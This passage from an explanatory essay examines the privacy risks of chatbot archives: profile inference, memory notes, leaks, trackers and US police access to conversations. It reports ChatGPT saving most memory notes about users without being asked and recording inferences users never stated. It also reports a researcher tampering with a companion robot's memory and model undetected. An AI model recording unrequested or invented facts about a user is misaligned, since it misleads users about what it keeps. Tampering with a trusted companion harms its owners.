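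Inferring a trait is different from identifying a person. A country, a gender and an age bracket fit millions of people, and Zaman and Garimella did not try to identify any of their donors. Identification becomes easier as details combine. Zaman and Hoque print a note that ChatGPT saved about a user, with the details changed to protect that person. It describes a 52-year-old who runs a commercial family farm and attends a local rehabilitation programme for severe depression. A neighbour might recognise the person from this description, though a stranger could not. Marta's sister would need only a few pages of the companion app's transcript to recognise her, even if it left out her name.

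Removing names still gives some protection. A thief could not search the file for Marta's name, and a profile that nobody can connect to her is hard to use against her. But the protection lasts only until somebody connects the profile to her, and companies may keep de-identified copies for years.

### Saved memory

Chatbots also build profiles to be useful. ChatGPT's memory feature writes short notes about a user and uses them in later conversations. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 such notes about 766 of their donors, an average of nine per person. They searched the message just before each note for commands such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found one in 4.64% of cases. ChatGPT had saved the other 95.36% without being asked.

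InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) reports a similar finding from a separate study of 80 people who obtained their archives under European data protection law. Of the 2,050 memories ChatGPT had stored about them, 52% contained psychological details. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories unprompted, so people seldom chose which facts it kept. They may not have objected, since they could turn the feature off, and some probably welcomed not having to repeat themselves.

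A note can also contain something the user never said. In the study that InternetUA describes, one person asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that they loved Nirvana. That guess is harmless and probably right, but a similar inference could turn Marta's questions about her tablets into a note that she distrusts doctors.

Zaman and Hoque's figures give little support to their claim that memory retains a disproportionate share of serious diagnoses. They rated 3.63% of the notes as high or extreme privacy risks, compared with 3.62% of the conversations. Stigmatised conditions made up 4.7% of the notes with health content and 8.1% of such conversations. Their point about wording is more convincing. In their examples, a question about a passing symptom becomes a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", which leaves out the doubt and the date. They don't count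 how often this happens.

The donors' data ended in February 2026. OpenAI has since introduced a process called Dreaming, which builds ChatGPT's memory in the background from many conversations, so the proportions may have changed. A profile drawn from many conversations at once would be harder to check, because its statements could not be traced to a single message.

### Personality

The personality test that Cögendez and colleagues used measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Their classifier placed each user in one of three levels on each trait. GeekWeek's *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować* reports accuracies between 35.0% and 61.8%, depending on the data. If the three levels were equally common, random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the lowest accuracy would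 be close to chance.

The study's most striking figure is a 44% relative improvement over a baseline in predicting extraversion from conversations about relationships and personal reflection. Accuracy would be about 48% if the baseline were 33%, and about 58% if it were 40%. Neither is close to a "high degree of certainty", which is how Infobae's *¿La inteligencia artificial puede deducir la personalidad de los usuarios* (2026) describes the researchers' ability to predict traits from most chats.

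Press reports also disagree about which traits were easiest to predict. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, names agreeableness and emotional stability, while Infobae names extraversion and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). The reports may be ranking different things. If most users have a similar level of agreeableness, a classifier can score well by assigning everyone that level, even if it has learned little about individual users.

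According to both reports, predictions improved with a longer history. Desmarais writes that the researchers consider the risk to any one person quite small but the risk at large scale major. This is a reasonable reading of the numbers, because if tailoring messages to personality works at all, someone who sends millions of them can misjudge many recipients and still influence many others.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, found much less. They asked three language models to estimate people's answers to a ten-question Big Five test from 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. A correlation of 1 would mean that estimates and answers rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.27, for the statement "tends to be lazy", so the estimates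 accounted for about 7% of the variation in answers to it. For the five traits, no correlation was above 0.25.

When the researchers repeated the estimates with one model, it gave nearly the same scores each time. Anyone who checked a profile by running the model again would therefore see a reassuring match, even if the profile was wrong.

The study may understate how well models can judge personality. A ten-question test is a rough measure of personality, the models had no special training, and each person gave only one interview, while a chatbot user might write years of messages. Other researchers have done better with other kinds of text. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an average correlation of 0.37 in a study of job interviews. University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* describes a study of stories and thoughts recorded by more than 160 people. The AI's scores were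 close to people's ratings of themselves, often closer than ratings by friends or family.

None of these three results comes from chatbot logs, so Cögendez and colleagues have the most direct evidence on an archive like Marta's. It suggests that personality can be inferred modestly well, with accuracy that varies by trait. The company running a chatbot has an advantage over someone who reads the archive later because, as *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) points out, a chatbot can draw out information about personality during the conversation.

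### Mental health

To test inferences about mental health, researchers need to know the truth about each person, and collecting that information creates another sensitive dataset. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) avoided this by generating conversations based on 240 profiles from a US health survey. Claude played each person, with instructions to treat personal information as private, and GPT-5.4 replied as the chatbot without seeing the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes, including age, occupation, depression and use of counselling, with up to three guesses for each.

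On average, it found grounds to guess at nine of the 21 attributes. Its first guess was right for 6.9, and one of its three guesses was right for 8.5. In the most revealing transcript, it got 11 attributes right on the first guess and 15 within three. The person in that transcript was a 43-year-old female medical practitioner who lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year. The simulated user sent only about 12 messages in a typical conversation, so a person could reveal a good deal in a single evening.

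Real users might reveal a different mix of attributes. Wang and colleagues compared their invented transcripts with real counselling sessions and found that both contained about nine attributes. The level of a person's depression came up in 86% of the invented conversations but only 27% of the real ones, while the person's sex came up in 25% of the invented conversations and 86% of the real ones. The study therefore probably overstates how much users reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about demographic details such as their sex.

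The researchers also chose equal numbers of people with low, moderate and serious distress, so two thirds of the profiles had at least moderate distress. A program that guesses that someone has a mental-health condition will often be right in such a group, but would be right less often among ordinary users.

### How a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a company screens 10,000 users' conversations for a condition that 5% of them have. Its classifier detects 80% of the people who have the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

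| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Do not have it | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flagged people, about 30%, have the condition. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because there are 19 times as many healthy people to be wrong about. If *p* is the share of people with the condition, the chance that a flagged person has it is

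sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The same classifier's flags would be correct much more often in a group where the condition is common. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, 195 of the 766 participants (about 25%) reached the cut-off on a questionnaire about recent depressive symptoms. At that rate, about 73% of the flags would be correct. A company that tested its classifier on volunteers like these and then applied it to all its users could badly overestimate how reliable the flags are. The paper treats the questionnaire as a measure of recent symptoms and uses its results only to describe groups, not to classify individual users.

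A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the example, a flagged person is about six times as likely to have the condition as the average user. That may be enough for an advertiser selling to people with the condition, or for an insurer or employer who loses little by turning away a healthy person. The mistake harms the 950 healthy people who were flagged, and they may never learn why they were turned away.

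The 400 people whom the classifier flags correctly face a different harm, because somebody now knows about a condition they may have told no one about. Zaman and Garimella observe a similar division in their results, where the model exposes people who fit its assumptions and misdescribes those who don't. Better classifiers would raise fewer false alarms, but they would also expose more of the people who have the condition.

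A false profile can also change how the chatbot that created it responds to the person. Wang and colleagues cite research in which telling a model about a user's mental health changed its safety responses. If Marta's chatbot had wrongly saved a note that she was depressed, it might answer a question about her thyroid tablets more cautiously, or attribute her tiredness to her mood. She could correct the note if she found it in her settings, but not a copy that another custodian had already made.

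## How archives leak, and what follows for the people in them

Conversations reach outsiders in four main ways: a company leaves a database open, a thief breaks in, a user shares a link that search engines pick up, or software on the chatbot's web page passes text to another firm. The number of records a researcher could read, which news reports usually lead with, matters less to the people in those records than whether anyone else took a copy and can tell whose records they are.

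### Open databases

App makers often rent storage from a cloud company and set the rules for who can read it. If the rules are too loose, a stranger who finds the address can read the contents without breaking in. Chat & Ask AI, an app that offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had this fault in its database on Google's Firebase platform. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that anyone could easily register as an "authenticated" user and reach the stored chats. A security researcher who goes by Harry extracted a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. The files contained complete chat histories with the times, the model, its settings and the name each user had given the chatbot, which is much the same record an investigator in Marta's case would ask for.

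Three other services made similar mistakes. Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two companion apps from one Hong Kong developer, sent their messages through a delivery server with no password, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025). Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that 302.ai, another intermediary between users and the large models, left a storage folder on Microsoft's cloud open to the public. The third service, which runs the small talking desktop robots Eilik and Eiliko, had no login check on some of its servers, according to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*.

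| Service and date of the report | What outsiders could read | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, October 2025 | 43 million messages, over 600,000 images and videos | Over 400,000 |
| Chat & Ask AI, early 2026 | 300 million messages | Over 25 million |
| 302.ai, autumn 2026 | Over 144,000 chat logs, plus 26,000 archives of conversation data | Private and business users |
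| Eilik and Eiliko, October 2026 | About 8.3 million conversations | 103,956 household internet addresses for Eiliko alone |

The Chat & Ask AI figures come from Harry. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users*, a summary marked as AI-generated, credits researchers at CovertLabs with a different count of over 406 million records from more than 18 million users. Both counts could be right. The record count may be higher because it includes items other than messages, such as settings or files. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that Harry's access also extended to users of other apps by the same developer, Codeway, and this could explain his higher user count. The two counts may also come from different days. None of these explanations is confirmed.

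By Harry's figures, the average user had only 12 messages in the database, while the typical donor in Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories had sent 427. Many of the people in this leak therefore probably revealed little. The two companion apps had roughly 100 messages per person, and the researchers who found them described much of the content as sexual.

Some of the people in these files had never chosen the company that exposed them. The 302.ai logs included customer-support chats from a maker of sex dolls, whose customers probably did not know that 302.ai existed. Some users had typed their birth dates and home addresses. The robot company's software also analysed the conversations every night to build household profiles with 24 categories of information, including names, ages and family relationships. Almost 32,000 of these profiles related to children.

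Sammy Azdoufal, the researcher who examined the robots, could change data as well as read it. He edited a robot's memory until it insisted that the Earth was flat, and he switched its voice and underlying model, which he says an owner could not notice. An intruder could use the same access to influence someone through a companion they already trust. Such access would also weaken the archive as evidence. If outsiders could have changed the data in Marta's companion app, its maker could argue that a stranger had planted the replies that turned her against her sister.

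In most of these cases, only the researchers are known to have looked at the exposed data. Codeway fixed its apps within hours of hearing from Harry. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that the 302.ai leak was discovered in early August 2026 and fixed about a month later. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals copied the 302.ai files, but notes that others could have found them the same way. In the robot case, intruders had already installed malware on one of the company's servers, which it shared with a college in Pakistan. Azdoufal found no evidence that they had replaced the robots' software, and the report does not establish that they read any conversations.

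### Theft

Someone posted data from Cuties AI, a platform for sexual AI companions, on a public hacking forum, so outsiders certainly have it. Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* (2026) reports about 144,000 email addresses, along with display names, the prompts people wrote to generate sexual images, links to the images and a stated preference for "female or trans". The page's description dates the breach to March 2026, but its summary field gives March 2025. Chat & Ask AI exposed more than a hundred times as many people, but the Cuties AI users are probably worse off because their prompts come with an email address and visitors to the forum could download both. Have I Been Pwned lets people check whether a breach includes their address, but it keeps this one out of its public search because appearing in it at all could harm someone.

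The clearest evidence that thieves use what they find in prompts comes from an experiment by HD Moore of the security firm Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Moore sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique fake secret such as a web address or a key to an Amazon cloud account. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that he sent each secret only once, to one provider. No legitimate system would use these secrets, so if someone tried one, Moore knew that the prompt had leaked and which provider he had sent it to.

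A researcher found signs of break-ins at three or more companies that host AI models. Thieves took a couple of hundred of the Amazon keys placed in fake prompts, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Real customers' prompts went through the same systems, so the thieves almost certainly copied those too.

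Moore also tested the promise of "zero retention", under which a provider should not store prompts. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models from July to October, and in about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Moore had sent it. Automatic software that checks links and stores nothing might explain a visit within seconds, but it would not explain one that late. Some US hosting companies were passing prompts on to this laboratory, so a customer's text could end up in China even if they had chosen an American provider.

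The experiment proves that someone stole and misused cloud keys, which a criminal can use immediately. It does not show that anyone searched the stolen text for marital quarrels or diagnoses.

### Shared links and trackers

When a user shares a chat, the service creates a web page that anyone with the link can open. If a search engine indexes the page, strangers can find it by searching for words in the conversation. This happened in 2025 with links to ChatGPT and Grok conversations, according to РИАМО's *Эксперты объяснили, как личные данные из чатов с ИИ попадают к посторонним*, a Russian news report. Users had created the links themselves but had not always considered that the chats would become searchable. The report also mentions a ChatGPT fault in March 2023 that showed some users the titles of other people's chats and some payment data, although the people affected had done nothing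 to expose them.

Trackers are code from other companies that a website loads to measure its visitors, show advertisements or run features such as a support window. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested trackers on 20 popular chatbot sites. They opened a new account on each site, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded everything the browser sent out. They searched that traffic for the prompt, the reply, the address of the chat page, and the test user's name and email, including scrambled versions of each.

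Seventeen of the 20 sites sent information to at least one outside company. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, though Gemini sent data to its owner's service, Google Analytics. In the most serious cases, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both sides of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay tool that records what appears on a visitor's screen so that the site's owner can watch the visit later. These three sites also showed the user's name and email address on the screen, so Clarity received those along with the conversation. The three companies' privacy policies list other recipients but not Clarity.

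Fifteen sites sent the address or identifier of individual chats to a total of 29 destinations. The address does not contain the conversation, but a recipient may be able to open the chat if the user has made it shareable. Even if the recipient can't open it, the address lets them recognise the same chat again.

Page titles revealed more than addresses did. Kimi, for example, put the prompt in the page title, where Google's advertising service collected it. Claude's site put a keyword from the prompt in the title and sent it to Intercom, which provides the site's support window. Intercom also received the user's name and email when the page loaded. Claude's privacy policy does list many of the outside companies on its site.

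Jazlan and colleagues found no content or identity going to third parties from private or temporary chats. This is encouraging, but only seven of the 20 chatbots offered such a mode, and the three that sent conversation text to Clarity did not. Private mode may also look safer than it is, because the researchers recorded normal sessions from the moment the page loaded but private ones only from the start of the private chat, so they would have missed anything the site sent earlier.

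The study covers one prompt per site in Chrome, which lacks the tracking protection built into Safari and Firefox. It doesn't cover mobile apps or anything that companies pass on from their own servers. It also doesn't show what the recipients did with the data, and Microsoft may never have read any of it. But each recipient now has part of the record, and a user who deletes a chat has no obvious way to delete these copies.

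### What a blackmailer did with therapy notes

None of the reports on these chatbot leaks describes anyone blackmailing a user with the contents. The best-documented case of extortion with intimate records comes from Vastaamo, which ran psychotherapy centres across Finland. An intruder broke into its patient database in 2018, and investigators later found a second intrusion in 2019. The blackmailer bragged that the username and password had both been "root", according to Krebs on Security's *Man Who Mass-Extorted Psychotherapy Patients Gets Six Years* (2024). The database held names, home addresses, identity numbers and therapists' session notes for about 33,000 patients.

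The extortion began only in 2020. The blackmailer first demanded bitcoin worth about €370,000 from Vastaamo, as Newsday reports. When the company refused, he started publishing patients' records on the dark web and sent patients messages demanding €200 or €500. More than 24,000 people reported receiving a demand, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*.

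Prosecutors said that about 20 patients paid. At those prices, the blackmailer would have made between €4,000 and €10,000 from tens of thousands of messages. The harm to patients was far greater than that sum suggests. The district court described the crimes as "very damaging" to people in a fragile state of mental health. According to Silicon UK, a lawyer for 1,500 of the victims told a Finnish newspaper that several had died by suicide after the leak. Her statement is not a court finding that the leak caused the deaths.

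In April 2024 the district court sentenced Aleksanteri Kivimäki to six years and three months in prison. Dark Reading's *Hacker sentenced after years of extorting psychotherapy patients* lists 20,745 counts of attempted aggravated blackmail, 20 of completed blackmail and 9,231 of spreading private information. He has always denied the crimes. The appeal court released him in September 2025 because he had already spent so long in custody, then raised the sentence to nearly seven years in February 2026. It took off one month because he had agreed compensation with some victims. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear his case in July 2026 and that police issued a wanted notice. His lawyer believes he is abroad.

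Vastaamo went bankrupt in 2021, the same year the Finnish data protection authority fined it €608,000. Its former chief executive received a three-month suspended sentence in 2023, but an appeal court acquitted him in December 2025 for lack of evidence of gross negligence.

To repeat this with a chatbot archive, a blackmailer would need intimate text, a way to tell whose it is and a way to contact that person. Vastaamo stored all of this in one place. The Cuties AI data comes close because it includes an email address for each account. Chattee and GiMe exposed no names or email addresses, but Malwarebytes warns that attackers could match the internet addresses and device identifiers they did expose with data from earlier breaches. A chatbot user can claim that an embarrassing passage was role-play, which is harder to say of a therapist's notes. But a thief could use a language model to pick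 out the most damaging passages from thousands of chat histories without reading them.

Vastaamo's patients first heard from the blackmailer about two years after the first break-in. Most of the chatbot leaks are less than two years old, so the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody copied the data.

### How the risk grows with copies and years

A simple calculation shows how the number of custodians and the length of time they keep records affect the risk. Suppose every custodian has the same chance *p* of a breach in any year, and that breaches are independent, meaning that one does not make another more or less likely. A custodian gets through a year without a breach with probability 1 − *p*. For *n* custodians to get through *t* years, this has to happen *nt* times, so the chance of at least one breach is

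1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If each of five custodians has a 99% chance of getting through any given year (*p* = 1%), the result over ten years is about 39%. The 1% is illustrative. If *p* were 0.1%, the result would be about 5%, and if it were 5%, about 92%. For small apps the true figure may be well above 1%. Malwarebytes reports that Harry found the Firebase fault in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he scanned, while according to the OECD summary, 196 of 198 apps had leaked user data. These scans disagree, and they count apps with a weakness at one moment, not the yearly rate of theft. Large AI companies may do much better.

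The formula gives the chance that at least one breach occurs, but a thief can take only what a custodian still has. If a company has a 1% chance of a breach each year, a message it keeps for ten years has about a 10% chance of being in its archive when a breach happens. If the company deletes the message after 30 days, the chance is about 0.08%. The old messages that Marta's regulator needs have been at risk the longest.

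Custodians also differ in how likely they are to leak. If one of the five had a 10% yearly risk and the others stayed at 1%, the ten-year chance of at least one leak would rise from 39% to 77%, so one careless company can pose more risk than the other four together. A requirement that every chatbot company keep logs would cover small ones like the makers of Chattee and GiMe.

The least realistic assumption is that the custodians fail independently, because companies rent the same storage and make the same mistakes with it. In the extreme case where all five always failed together, the ten-year chance of a breach would fall to about 10%, but each breach would expose all five sets of records.

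The number of custodians can also grow without a breach. Character.AI may sell user data in its insolvency proceedings, according to court documents described by the BBC and relayed in Gazzetta.gr's *Η σκοτεινή πλευρά της AI*. Disney's $20 million purchase of some of the company's assets excludes user data, but another buyer could acquire that data. Attorneys general from 40 US states have asked the court to protect children and personal data.

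Linking a person's records adds more to the expected damage from breaches than to the chance of one. Suppose five custodians each hold a different fifth of a person's conversations, and each has a 1% chance of a breach every year. Over ten years, they would have an average of 0.5 breaches between them, each exposing a fifth of the history, so the average loss is about a tenth of it. If a sixth custodian with the same risk stores a joined copy for investigators, the chance of at least one breach rises from 39% to 45%, but the average loss doubles to about a fifth, because a breach of the joined copy exposes everything.

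Even this understates the difference for someone like Marta. Her companion app may know her only by a nickname, while her shopping agent has her full name and address. A thief who stole one file would have either her secrets or a way to reach her, but a thief with the joined copy would have both, as Vastaamo's blackmailer did. A thief who stole both files might not need the joined copy if they shared an identifier. Jazlan and colleagues found that Perplexity and SeaArt sent scrambled email addresses to outside firms, and the same email always produces the same scrambled code. A regulator, or anyone who stole the files, could use such a code to match Marta's accounts.

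## How police and governments get at the conversations

Police can often obtain AI conversations through compelled access, which is disclosure forced by a warrant, subpoena, court order or statute. They can also read a conversation when the user agrees to a search or the company decides to report it. In the United States, what officers must show beforehand varies greatly between these routes.

| Route | What it can reach | What US law requires |
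|---|---|---|
| Search of a phone with consent | Whatever the owner's apps display | The owner's voluntary agreement |
| Search of a phone without consent | The same | In most cases, a warrant |
| Demand to the company for account details | Name, address, payment details, session times, internet addresses | A subpoena |
| Demand to the company for the conversations | Prompts, replies, uploaded files | In practice, a warrant |
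| Reverse request | Every account that typed a given phrase | A warrant, though courts disagree about whether such warrants are valid |
| Emergency disclosure | Anything the company holds | The company's good-faith belief that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay |
| Foreign-intelligence demand | Conversations of a foreigner abroad | Yearly court approval of the programme, with no warrant for each person |

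A judge issues a warrant after finding probable cause, a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime. Prosecutors can usually issue a subpoena without asking a judge. Session times count as account details, so police could learn with a subpoena, without showing probable cause, that Marta opened her companion app at two in the morning on forty nights.

### Searching the phone or asking the company

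The simplest route is to get the conversations from the suspect rather than the AI company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which the suspect gave police his passcode and agreed to a search. They found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. In what appears to be the same case, TechSpot reports that he also asked whether there was "any way they could know it was me". He pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received five years' probation.

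When police seek conversations from the company, the main law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what communication and remote-storage services can disclose. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers chatbots. For over 20 years, US courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, and search terms as its content. By the same reasoning, prompts and replies are content, so police need a warrant for them.

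The statute's wording lets the government obtain some stored content with less than a warrant. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that this was unconstitutional for email, and technology companies have since made a warrant their standard requirement. OpenAI's policy is to disclose what users write only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a looser policy that also mentions subpoenas and court orders, though the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's Grok prompts.

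A ruling on 3 December 2026 makes Pfefferkorn's reading less secure. In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI asked a federal court in California to keep the killer's ChatGPT logs sealed, relying partly on the Stored Communications Act. HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case* reports that the judge ordered their release with narrow redactions and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT in this context. The dispute was about publishing court documents, and another company might argue the point better. But if other judges conclude that the Act does not cover chatbots, its warrant requirement won't protect these conversations, and their protection would depend on the Constitution and each company's policy.

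OpenAI's published count of government requests for user data is small and out of date. According to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the company reported 71 requests in the second half of 2024 and about half as many in the first half. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users when she wrote in October 2025. The counts end before the first known federal warrant to OpenAI became public, and she expected the publicity to bring many more requests.

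A new kind of request can spread quickly. In 2016, Google received its first geofence warrant, a demand for data on every phone in a given area at a given time. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. At their peak, they made up over a quarter of all US warrants sent to Google. Whether chatbot requests will grow as quickly is a guess, but the conditions are similar because one company holds a large, searchable store of data and investigators have learned that it will comply.

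### Starting from the words and looking for the person

In an ordinary warrant, investigators name a suspect and ask for that person's records, but in a reverse request they describe some activity and ask the company who did it. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI had elements of both. An undercover agent had been chatting with the unidentified administrator of several child-abuse sites on the dark web, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. In September 2025 investigators obtained a warrant for the account used to enter that prompt in April and receive the matching reply. They asked for the user's name, internet addresses, payment data and other conversations, and OpenAI sent them a spreadsheet.

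The Congressional Research Service classifies this as a reverse warrant. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, call it targeted, because investigators were already looking for a particular person and lacked only his name. Pfefferkorn considers it properly limited. The prompt was odd enough, and the replies long enough, that they were very unlikely to match an innocent user's conversation.

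She worries that a company that can find one account from an unusual prompt can presumably list thousands from a common one. Suppose police investigating a fraudulent supplement seller asked for everyone who had discussed its products with a chatbot. Marta would be on the list, although she is one of the victims. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns. A strict reading would rule out such a list, but a company can change its policy, and a court can override it.

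Courts disagree about reverse warrants. In 2024 a federal appeals court found a geofence warrant invalid because it resembled a general warrant, an open-ended permission to search that the Constitution prohibits. Colorado's highest court took a middle position in *People v. Seymour* in 2023. It recognised a privacy interest in search history under the state constitution, and it required judges to review such warrants especially strictly because online searches also involve free expression.

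### The third-party doctrine and location data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. Under the third-party doctrine, police are not conducting a search when they obtain information that a person voluntarily gave to someone else. The Supreme Court developed this rule in the 1970s in cases about a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips and the phone numbers a subscriber dialled. Applied literally, the rule would leave almost everything people tell a chatbot without constitutional protection.

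The Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to apply the doctrine to a week of location records held by a phone company, because they revealed so much and nobody can carry a phone without producing them. It narrowed the doctrine further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026.

The case began when a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019. Police served Google with a geofence warrant for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymised data on 19 users. Officers chose nine to examine more closely, then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

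The Court held that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours. Justice Kagan, who wrote the opinion, rejected the government's argument that he had shared the data voluntarily by switching on Location History. She reasoned that almost everything on a smartphone requires such a choice, and that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things with their phones. She compared Location History to a personal journal and to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them.

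A search can still be lawful, and the Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether each step of the warrant had probable cause and was specific enough. Two of the six justices would also have ruled at least the second and third steps unlawful, because the officers themselves chose whose data to examine. The appeals court can also reconsider whether the officers' good-faith reliance on the warrant allows the evidence to be used. Justice Alito, dissenting, considers Chatrie's chances of excluding it "virtually zero", so his conviction may stand even if his case has established an important principle.

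### Why chatbot text is unsettled

Kagan's reasoning fits a chat history rather well, because a companion app's transcript is closer to a journal than a list of coordinates is. Suarez and Mieczkowski, both practising lawyers, think the argument for protecting chats is strong, but they warn that *Chatrie* alone is not enough to support it, because that decision concerns people's movements rather than their prompts. They would combine it with *Warshak*, which protects the content of messages that a provider stores. As of July 2026, the Supreme Court had not settled whether chats are protected.

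Google's location log filled up in the background, whereas a chatbot user writes a prompt deliberately and wants the company's system to process it. A court could decide that sending a prompt resembles giving a deposit slip to a bank. It could also decide that the user wants an answer from software and, like a Gmail user, doesn't expect an employee to read what they write. The second view seems closer to how people use these systems, but some courts have leaned towards the first.

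In January 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a trade-secret claim because the plaintiff had developed her ideas in ChatGPT. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains that the judge treated this as voluntarily sharing them with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. The ruling came in a civil case, before *Chatrie*. AI companies make similar arguments when users sue them. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its terms "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. A prosecutor could quote the same terms to argue that users had no reason to expect privacy.

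The most direct judicial support for that argument is *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, which Pennsylvania's highest court decided in December 2025. Police investigating a rape had used a reverse warrant to ask Google who had searched for the victim's name or address. Someone had searched for the address shortly before the attack, and that search led police to John Kurtz. The lead opinion concluded that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, because he had chosen to give his search terms to a company that openly told users it collected such data, and because people can avoid doing this more easily than they can avoid carrying a phone.

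A prompt resembles a search term much more than a location record does, so a prosecutor would certainly rely on *Kurtz*. But Kagan's opinion, six months later, rejected much the same reasoning about voluntary choice. *Kurtz* also concerned a few words typed into a search box, while a prompt can be a paragraph about the writer's motives and fears. A later court could still limit *Chatrie* to location data and leave *Kurtz* in force. Pfefferkorn points out that many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly in this way.

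Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority's result for a different reason, in an opinion no other justice joined. He would ask whether the data is the user's property. Chatrie could edit, export and delete his location history and exclude others from it, so Gorsuch regarded it as his even though Google stored it. This approach could also protect chats, because chatbot users often have similar controls and OpenAI's terms give its users ownership of the replies.

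Whether the Constitution requires a warrant for chats matters even though police already tend to get one. A defendant generally cannot have evidence excluded just because a company disclosed it in breach of the Stored Communications Act, but can ask for exclusion if the search violated the Constitution. The question would also matter to users of a small companion app that hands over conversations in response to a subpoena.

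### What a valid warrant can take

A warrant for a chat history can reach far beyond the subject of an investigation. Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, faces charges of misleading investors and misusing their money. On 15 June 2026 his lawyers asked a Manhattan court to block a demand to OpenAI for his ChatGPT records. They argued that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would expose his communications with them, according to *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026). Lee calls the demand a subpoena, but the judge's order quoted in the article calls it a warrant. The judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled.

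Suarez and Mieczkowski report that she then refused to block it. She did not decide whether any of the material was privileged, and left Kim free to claim privilege later for specific items. By then OpenAI would probably have handed over the text, which limits what a successful claim could achieve. Kim was at least able to object, but a user cannot challenge a warrant beforehand if a court forbids the company to tell them about it.

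A ruling about text messages suggests one limit on what investigators may keep. Steptoe's *When a Responsive Text Does Not Make the Entire Thread Responsive* (2026) describes the case of Daniel Chu, the former head of a failed car-loan company. Agents with valid warrants had marked whole message threads as relevant because each contained a few relevant messages. The threads also included exchanges with his family and messages from far outside the period under investigation. The judge excluded some of the threads but declined to exclude everything the searches had produced.

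The same problem would be worse with a companion app, where two years of conversation may form a single thread. If police had a warrant for Marta's chats about the supplement seller, this reasoning would count against keeping what she wrote about her sister, but somebody would already have read enough of it to know what it was about.

### Should conversations with an AI be privileged?

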